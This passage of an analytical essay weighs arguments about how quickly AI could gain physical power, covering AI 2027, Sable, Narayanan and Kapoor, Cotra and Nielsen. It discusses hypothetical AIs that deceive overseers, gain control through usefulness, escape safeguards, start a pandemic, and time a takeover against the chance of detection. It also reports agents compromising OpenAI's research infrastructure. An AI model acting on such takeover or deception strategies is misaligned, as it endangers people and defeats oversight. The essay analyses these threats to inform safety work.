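Epoch AI suggests that researchers choose one technology, specify how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. It knows of only one public example, Binder's design for solar power that could double within weeks. Epoch AI argues that a simpler case can be informative even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could develop molecular manufacturing in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, people would at least know which extra abilities a superintelligence would need.

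Epoch AI also gives examples of engineers who correctly worked out a future technology, though it admits that it chose successful ones. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. That gap is relevant to the objection that such AI is too far off to matter, because even after Tsiolkovsky got the physics right, people needed decades of building and testing.

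Yudkowsky and Soares think AI would need much less time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they first concede that a civilization that thinks a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times as fast, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour.

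But they argue that an intelligent AI could shorten the remaining hour as well. It might find the answer in existing data. If not, it could look for a faster test, run many tests at once, or build faster testing equipment. It could also design a machine that works whichever theory turns out to be true, as engineers did when they gave the first GPS satellites two clock settings, one with Einstein's corrections and one without.

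These are sensible ways to save time, and human scientists use all of them. To help judge how much they save, the table shows how long a project would take if each round of experiments had to wait for the previous round's results and thinking took no time.

| Number of rounds | One day per round | One week per round | One month per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
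| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 19 years | 83 years |

Better thinking reduces the number of rounds, and better equipment makes each one shorter. Running tests in parallel helps when the AI already knows what to compare, as with the 322 proteins, but not when each test depends on the result of the one before. Moriarty's team, for example, switched from diamond to silicon only after months of poor images had shown how hard diamond was to work with.

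Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years and titotal's estimate of decades both fit in this table, and nobody has good evidence about which row is right. Kokotajlo suggests spreading guesses for each input, including experiments, computing and ideas, over many orders of magnitude. That is reasonable, and with guesses that wide, nobody is justified in being confident that AI will build such machines soon or that it won't this century.

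Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples support their case less than they think. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years, and although its scientists kept finding better methods, they finished only two years early, a saving of 13%. Einstein completed his theory of gravity in 1915, and astronomers tested it on new data in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait didn't hold up science because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But gravity follows one law that fits on a single line, while chemists who work with surfaces and large molecules deal with many small effects at once and often can't tell beforehand which ones matter.

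The germanium tip is a more relevant example. Two simulations of the same event gave opposite answers, and both were approximations because the exact equations are too hard to solve. A better simulation might settle the matter without an experiment, and AI has already improved methods for calculating how atoms bond. One commenter on the forum essay about nanobots argues that an AI would need computationally demanding simulations only for its basic building blocks, just as engineers simulate a transistor in detail once and then treat it as a simple part. In reply to similar arguments, titotal says that good quantum simulations can take weeks even on a supercomputer. When an experiment went wrong, an AI would also still have to find out why, for instance whether somebody had contaminated a sample.

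titotal argues that laboratory work would also be an obstacle for an AI that wants results within a few years. People would run experiments at human speed, and they would probably need more than a few years to build a fully automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thinks a million superintelligences with a whole country's help could build such a laboratory in a year or two, and that people following an AI's instructions could work much faster than scientists do now. Both views are guesses, but Kokotajlo's requires a great deal of cooperation.

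People therefore have some control over how soon this technology arrives. The forum essay argues that the operators of a superintelligence could probably delay molecular machines for years if they wanted to, with a little help from the rest of the world. An AI would need very specific facts about molecular machines, which would be hard to get from experiments that seemed to be about something else. But the operators may not want a delay, because molecular machines would also be useful to doctors and manufacturers.

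## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that intelligence does not bring power

If the operators of a superintelligence can delay its molecular machines by refusing it a laboratory, then what an AI can do depends partly on what people let it use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, built their view of AI on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet. They call it "normal" because they think it will change the economy over decades, as those technologies did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

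Unlike Dettmers and Brooks, who rely on machines staying limited, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They argue that a very capable AI can still have very little power, so this year's mathematical proofs don't refute their argument.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes no sense to place different species and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, as people who warn about superintelligence often do. They replace intelligence with capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them change the planet's climate.

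Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe would take two steps. Growing capability would have to give an AI a lot of power, and that power would have to lead to people losing control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure a powerful AI's goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what capable AI can access and do.

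The comparison with our ancestors supports only part of this argument. It shows that intelligent beings can go a very long time without much power. But people invented the tools themselves, which no other species managed, so intelligence was still necessary. An AI also starts in a much better position than a Stone Age hunter, because it can already read most of what people have written.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people working with AI, since people use tools. The usual comparison is with unaided people. Chess is an exception, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, prepared for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says performance is limited by computation in chess, by the nature of the task in writing, and by missing knowledge in medical research. More computing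 helps most with tasks limited by computation, and he thinks "most tasks aren't like chess".

This claim is hard to test. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could count as a machine overtaking mathematicians or as people doing better mathematics with AI. The difference becomes clear only when the AI could do all the work without the people, or when it stops working for them.

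### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor think good forecasters are already close to the limit that the available information allows, because much of the error in a forecast comes from chance. If an election is a coin toss, nobody can do better than 50%. On persuasion, they criticize experiments in which the subjects had little to lose. In one, the AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion. The result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into disabling a safety system.

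Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, that they did not mean biological limits. Better polls and better software improve human forecasts too. This answers Alexander's point about evolution but leaves open how close today's best teams are to the limit, which only a long series of forecasting contests could settle.

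Even if both predictions are right, an AI could gain from doing a great deal of ordinary work. A sympathetic article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says the essay mentions this risk only briefly. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do something dangerous for a skilled manipulator. A con artist who approaches 1,000 people will probably persuade none of them, while an AI that is no more persuasive but approaches ten million will recruit about 1,000. Many of the others might report the AI, which would help defenders.

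Hacking may also be a more worrying skill than forecasting or persuasion. It would be more useful to an AI trying to escape control, and it is more like chess, because speed helps and the attacker can quickly see whether an attack has worked. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI helps defenders find security flaws before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Their reply is good as long as the defenders have AI that they can trust and that is about as capable as the attacker.

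### Four stages with different speeds

The essay's case for slow change separates stages of AI progress that people often treat as one. The last stage, diffusion, is the spread of a technology through firms and society. Brooks's four time scales make a similar separation.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as language models | They crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
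| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A product has to be reliable as well as capable, and much of what an organization knows isn't written down |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | They need time to learn, and mistakes can be costly |
| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Many people have to agree to change together |

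Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Uses in which mistakes are dangerous change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases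 in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors noticing the sepsis first.

Danger also slows learning. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because nobody could put thousands of unsafe cars on real roads.

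These examples are good evidence about hospitals, courts and roads, but weaker evidence about software and research, where an AI can practice easily and could do the most to improve itself.

### Is AI spreading slowly?

A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after the first mass-market model, so AI seems to have spread much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that most of the 40% seldom used it. People used AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers who ran the survey estimated that this much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

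The 2025 guide adds more examples of light use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. About 12% of US doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

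Later figures suggest that use at work has grown quickly. Todd's review of forecasts put the share of work tasks done with AI help at 5.7% by the end of 2025. If that is roughly comparable with the survey's share of hours, AI use at work grew between 1.6-fold and 11-fold in 16 months. Even at the slowest rate in that range, it would double three more times by about 2031, reaching almost half of all work. That projection is probably too fast, because growth usually slows once the most eager users have adopted a technology, but growth would have to slow a lot for AI to take as long to spread as electricity did.

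Using AI for half of all work wouldn't necessarily transform the economy, though. Based on the survey's figures, an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI for 46% of work would raise productivity by about 11%. That would be a very large gain by normal economic standards, but people would still be doing the work. Better AI would raise the 25% figure, and productivity would rise much further if firms no longer needed people for whole jobs.

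Few new industries have reached $100 billion a year in revenue as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but that is only about 0.1% of the world economy. Adoption has been fast by historical standards, as Narayanan and Kapoor's critics say, but the two authors' prediction that large economic effects would lag well behind capabilities has also held up so far.

### A robot sent to buy paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the paperclip scenario as a story about an AI that takes an instruction too literally, and they think the story ignores how organizations adopt technology. An AI would have to perform well at less important decisions before anyone gave it control over important ones. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and the maker would redesign it. An AI without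 common sense would therefore fail long before it had the power to take over the world's resources.

This is a good answer to the literal version of the story, and today's AI makes the answer stronger. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the most advanced systems seem much more human than Bostrom and others could have expected. A current chatbot would easily understand that someone who wants paperclips doesn't want stolen ones.

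But Bostrom's scenario doesn't require the AI to misunderstand people. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* argues that the version in which an AI obeys a careless command too literally misleads readers. Bostrom's AI can understand what people want and still have a different goal, so while it is weak it has a reason to bring back the paperclips politely, pay for them and wait until it is stronger.

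Narayanan and Kapoor also consider this possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. Such an AI behaves well during tests and causes harm once it has enough power. They describe this as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI to look for deception, and protect important systems so that one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. They acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models.

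Giving an AI more power gradually, as it proves reliable, is a good way to catch incompetence, but a much less reliable way to catch an AI that behaves well only because it doesn't yet have enough power to win. If an AI's mistakes are random, 30,000 tasks without a serious failure are enough for 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. But if it is waiting until it has enough power, even 30 million harmless tasks wouldn't reveal that.

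Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is fair, but astronomers didn't treat a 2% chance as a reason to stop tracking the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, so they don't accept the distance objection's conclusion that there is nothing to do yet.

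### Why firms might hand over power anyway

An AI doesn't have to seize power if people keep giving it more authority. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity unless people deliberately change how they deploy AI. A company that lets AI make decisions in seconds may beat one that waits for a manager, and armies face the same pressure.

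Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. They say that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person will either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that slow the work down less, such as regular audits, alarms that call a person only when something looks wrong, automatic shut-offs, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. Their essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest.

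They also expect careless companies to lose. Of the four self-driving car companies they discuss, Waymo was the most cautious and became the most successful. Cruise lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits. Four companies is a small sample, and self-driving cars favour the argument because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm and regulators have been slow.

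A loss of control over AI would be worse than either case, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $10 billion by giving its AI more freedom, at a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The company's expected loss is $1 billion, so the decision looks profitable, but the world's expected loss is $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address such races with regulation that makes companies pay for the harm they cause. No fine can make a company pay for harm a hundred times greater than its worth, so governments would have to set the rules beforehand.

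OpenAI's use of agents in its own research partly tests these predictions. The company gave agents a lot of work in 2026, but people still set the priorities and often had to step in. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would move towards specifying and supervising work.

OpenAI's response when agents compromised its research infrastructure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. They expect the robot that steals paperclips to be shut down immediately and redesigned, but OpenAI only paused one kind of training for two weeks, probably because the agents were too useful to shut down.

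One AI company isn't representative of employers. A bank or hospital has less use for agents and more to fear from regulators, and the models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work weren't yet good enough to work as employees. Most firms therefore still have an ordinary commercial reason to keep agents under close control, though that reason will disappear if agents become reliable.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it will, firms can save money by automating supervision too. People could still keep that job by law or by choice, but that would mean giving up some profit, and every competitor would have to do the same.

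### What happens if AI automates AI research

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis so that it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. They argued that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, so people have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. In their view, an AI that improved its own design would still face outside limits, such as laws, slow organizations and the need for real-world experiments. They said that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself.

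That reservation has become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

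In November the two started a research organization with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure how close AI is to improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which mostly concern well-defined tasks that people gave to agents. The rejections are a reason to doubt that AI can run a research programme by itself today, though agents that do most of the well-defined work can still speed one up.

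### Which parts depend on timing

Slow diffusion is the weakest safeguard inside AI companies, which have the most capable AI. A company can use a new model the day training ends, without having to persuade customers, retrain a cautious workforce or wait for a regulator's licence. Its agents might be designing much better models while schools and hospitals were still learning to use those from 2026. Slow diffusion would then delay the economic effects of superintelligence, but not its creation or its first chance to escape control.

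*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, makes a related criticism. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies or that AI can therefore be controlled without technical breakthroughs. Electricity also spread slowly, but AI systems, unlike electricity, may have to be prevented from copying themselves to other computers.

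Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if superintelligence came early. It would still take time to gain physical power, because thinking faster doesn't create mines or power stations. Limiting each system's access, monitoring what it does and protecting power grids against attack would still help. How much they would help depends on how much more capable the AI is than whatever is guarding against it. If capabilities rise steadily, people can use a trusted model to watch a slightly better one. If they jump, the only AI good enough to watch the new system might be another copy of it, which could have the same hidden goal.

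Researchers disagree about how likely such a jump is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates because there is no record of similar events to base them on. But distrusting the estimates does not justify treating the chance as zero.

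When a superintelligence might arrive also affects which policies make sense. Narayanan and Kapoor want many people to have access to powerful AI, partly so that defenders can use it and no company or government gains too much control. They acknowledge that encouraging developers to publish their models could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrives, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course works for most policies, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has published it.

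## Scenarios in which AI gains control before it has its own industry

People might lose the ability to stop an AI while they are still doing all its physical work. If so, counting the years until AI has its own mines and factories overestimates how far off the danger is. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI no smarter than people could be dangerous without bodies. It compares such AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

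The comparison leaves out that people on another planet would have their own power stations, while AIs run on ours. An AI that destroyed civilization too soon would quickly lose its electricity. Two detailed stories from 2025 deal with this problem in different ways.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It has one ending in which people stay in charge and another, called the race ending, in which they die.

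By autumn 2027 in the story, a fictional American company relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's interests. The race ending continues like this:

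| Date in the story | Who is in control | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Officials depend on Agent-5's advice but could probably still "pull the plug" | People |
| Mid-2028 | Officials almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends | People, who build new factories under its direction |
| End of 2028 | Agent-5 | People and robots, with a million new robots a month |
| 2029 | A merger of the American and Chinese AIs | Mostly robots |
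| Mid-2030 | The merged AI, which kills nearly everyone | Robots |
| 2035 | The AI | Robots, which have turned trillions of tonnes of planetary material into satellites |

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. That is a year before the factories make a million robots a month, and more than seven years before anything on the scale of the paperclip scenario. In this scenario, someone who waited to worry until AI had that power over matter would be much too late.

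In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power by being useful, much as Christiano warned, rather than by escaping from its data centre. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the notes that an escape is possible but not the most likely path, because people might notice it and the AI has more to gain by staying. The story assumes that Agent-5 is extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics, but not that it can talk anyone into anything.

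Until the robots arrive, Agent-5 relies on people for nearly all physical work. Workers wearing augmented-reality glasses follow its instructions on building sites, and the first robot factories use materials from human mines. It doesn't attempt a coup in 2027 because people still have the physical advantage, and waiting a few years matters very little to it compared with the risk of losing for good.

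The least convincing part of the scenario is the production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year was plausible two years later, by the end of 2030, but they assumed human managers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, though they say they are very uncertain about this. If the conversion took ten years instead of one, Agent-5 would already have political control, but people would have ten years to take it back.

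Kokotajlo and Lifland also warn that "much of this is guesswork". They consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and think AI's improvement during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. They compare guessing such an AI's later strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even if unlikely.

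### Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes three chapters to an AI called Sable. Kraus (2025) outlines the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable gets past its developer's safeguards, runs a secret copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a full superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Eventually it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and launches probes into space.

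Sable therefore attacks people before it has any industry, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots can replace them. Sable's order is much riskier for an AI, because it still needs people to supply its computers with electricity and spare parts during the plague, which lasts for years. Sable becomes independent through molecular machines. If those took decades to develop, as titotal thinks they might, it would have to depend on the survivors until then.

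In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the exact technologies in the last of these chapters speculative. These include artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, computers the size of stars, and machines that take hydrogen from stars for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says the book presents the whole story as only one example of how a disaster might happen.

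For the story to end as it does, Sable has to keep running after the attack until it has its own factories, though it doesn't need star-sized computers. *AI 2027* gives a more believable explanation of how an AI could keep running during that period.

### How many people an AI needs

The writer Richard Hanania doubted that an AI could work its way up to ruling the world. Some readers replied that it wouldn't have to rule people because killing them is easier. That may be true, but killing everyone helps an AI only if it doesn't need them.

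*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for AI having its own industry. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, make chips and replace worn-out machines. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten.

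In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He points to the limits of robot hands and to how widely work is spread across the world. If a machine at a mine in Chile does 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%.

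Lee also worries about unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then because automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is reasonable for chip plants, where the profits are huge, but less so for the thousands of small companies that supply them.

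Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Lee, a sceptic about robots, agrees that the number is large. But he thinks an AI could in theory run a society by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything.

Lee doesn't expect the workers to put up with this. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is less sure, and points out that Joseph Stalin became dictator with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. Stalin also depended on other people for his food and electricity, so depending on workers doesn't prevent someone from ruling them. But he had many human allies who expected to benefit, and an AI would probably need some too.

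Byrnes also thinks an AI could survive a much worse start than most people imagine. Suppose everyone died and left one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty buildings and make more robots from scrap. Solar cells can last 30 years and AI chips can last decades, so the AI would have a long time to learn to make new ones. It could use simple, slow chipmaking methods that are too expensive for companies to use today.

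A critic answered that power grids would fail within days and that the AI would run out of electricity within two weeks. That would stop a big data centre, but Byrnes's single chip could run on about 20 square metres of solar panels, plus batteries for the night. A powerful AI chip uses about 700 watts, sunlight averages roughly 170 watts per square metre, and a panel turns about a fifth of that into electricity.

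The robots are a bigger problem. Growing from two robots to 20 million, roughly Cotra's guess at how many people AI needs now, would take 23 doublings. The number would have to double about every 15 months to get there before the solar cells wore out. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year, as does Binder, but both estimates start from a complete, working economy, while Byrnes's AI would start with scrap. However, an AI that began with a million robots would need only four or five doublings, and each could take more than six years. A small AI population might also need far fewer than 20 million robots.

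The fewer capable robots there are, the riskier it would generally be for an AI to act without people. Companies made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most of those couldn't do useful work, so an AI that removed people today would very probably destroy itself.

### Whether the delay makes people safer

An AI that understands it still depends on human industry has a reason to wait. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, argues that once AI systems control the leading AI companies, the hard part of replacing humanity is automating the economy. In its scenario, the AIs spend several years helping people build robots, and most people welcome this because it makes them richer.

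An AI could act before it owns every factory if it were confident that it could build them before the old equipment wears out. Waiting improves its chances of succeeding but gives people more time to discover what it is doing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI's chance of surviving without people is 10% now and rises steadily to 90% over ten years as people build robots. Each year, people also have a fixed chance of finding out that it is hostile and shutting it down.

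| Chance each year that people stop it | Best time for the AI to act | Chance that it gets that far and survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | After 10 years | 74% |
| 10% | After 8 years | 32% |
| 30% | After 2 years | 13% |

If people hardly ever catch a hostile AI, its dependence on them gives them ten years and little else. Good detection gives them time and also makes them safer, because it cuts the AI's chance of success from 74% to 13%. An AI with odds that poor might prefer to cooperate or bargain. But if it acted anyway, it would do so early, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

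The table assumes a constant chance of detection. In *AI 2027* that chance falls, because Agent-5 helped design its own monitoring system and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. In the real world, detection could also improve if researchers learn to identify an AI's goals.

The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Hanania accepts that an AI would need laboratories and experiments, which "at least buys some time" to work on alignment, but he fears that people told the danger is 100 years off will never start. Cotra likewise says people shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient AI population before introducing safeguards, because AI might take control and keep it while still depending on people for important physical work.

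### Steps that people could notice or block

Kraus doubts that Sable would get very far. More careful researchers might notice its hidden goals. Better security at the company might stop it from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at laboratories might prevent the pandemic. Cheap AI models could monitor what a more capable one writes and remembers. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other competent AI agents, and some of them might help people.

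Kraus also finds it implausible that the world stays so passive. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, yet its developer does no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 lets us compare the story with reality. Kraus was right that people would be more alarmed by then, as the calls for mandatory safety rules show. But OpenAI's two-week pause after its agents compromised its research infrastructure is uncomfortably close to the story.

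Security is also harder now than when Kraus wrote. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading AI agents had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help, though the network had no active defenders.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029. For example, he estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would then infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out.

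Such defences wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it. Buterin acknowledges that this works only if the AI doesn't already run everyone's security, can't disable all the defences at once, and doesn't control so much of the information people receive that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that real events would probably be messier than the AI 2027 scenario. But he asks who would build the defences, since in the race ending all the best AIs are hostile and could do good work on most safety projects while doing bad work on the few that mattered. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind them would probably lose. Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems manageable when physical infrastructure takes years to build.

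Davidson is right that slow construction protects people from an attacker, but it also slows the installation of air filters and sensors in millions of buildings. The advantage goes to whoever starts first, and people can start now, though it is less certain that they will. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario up to 2035, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the defences in time.

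A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests the simpler safeguard of keeping people in control of dangerous equipment such as robot factories and military drones. As long as they are, an AI can't complete the last step, however clever it is. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view and has the same weakness. People may hand over the equipment because a competitor has done so, as the armies of both countries do in *AI 2027*.

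Many steps in both stories look easy to block individually. This is good evidence that neither story will happen as written, and their authors agree. It is weaker evidence against such scenarios in general, because an AI that met an obstacle could try another route or wait. The sceptics' case is strongest where one safeguard blocks many routes, as human control of the power supply does today.

### Dangerous technology without a rogue AI

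Dependence on power stations protects people only from an attacker that wants the electricity to stay on. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worries more about attackers that don't care whether it stays on. He argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, and that whether the AI itself gets out of control is secondary.

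Nielsen builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Some undiscovered technology may be cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, AI that speeds up science could find it much sooner than people would, and could explain it to someone with little expertise.

Nielsen's main example of such a person is a member of a doomsday cult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. They made chemical weapons and killed dozens of people, but their attacks had limited success. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

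If Nielsen is right, it is a mistake to judge the danger by when AI will have robots and factories. A cult would need only advice and some equipment that people already have, and it wouldn't have to keep any industry running after an attack. Nielsen's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to act in the physical world, but his argument about cults relies mostly on its ability to outthink people. The argument is therefore a strong reply to someone who thinks AI is harmless until it can build things by itself, though it doesn't make the literal paperclip scenario any more likely.

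Nielsen makes the controversial argument that much alignment work may have increased the overall danger. He says that training AI to behave well makes it a better product, which attracts money and speeds up the race to superintelligence. Meanwhile, armies, criminals and others can build or modify versions with fewer restrictions. His argument could be true of work that mainly helps to sell chatbots, but it isn't a good reason to neglect alignment, because a superintelligence with hostile goals would be dangerous even if every cult disappeared. Nielsen himself says that keeping control of AI may well be helpful.

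He thinks the best objection is that people usually deal with dangerous inventions as they arise. Governments can restrict equipment, police can look for people who want to misuse it, and defenders will have superintelligence too. He accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of technologies and will probably keep working in the short term. He notes that someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would have expected disaster, without foreseeing the laws and institutions that people would develop. But those institutions developed over thousands of years, and AI may leave only a few years to develop new ones.
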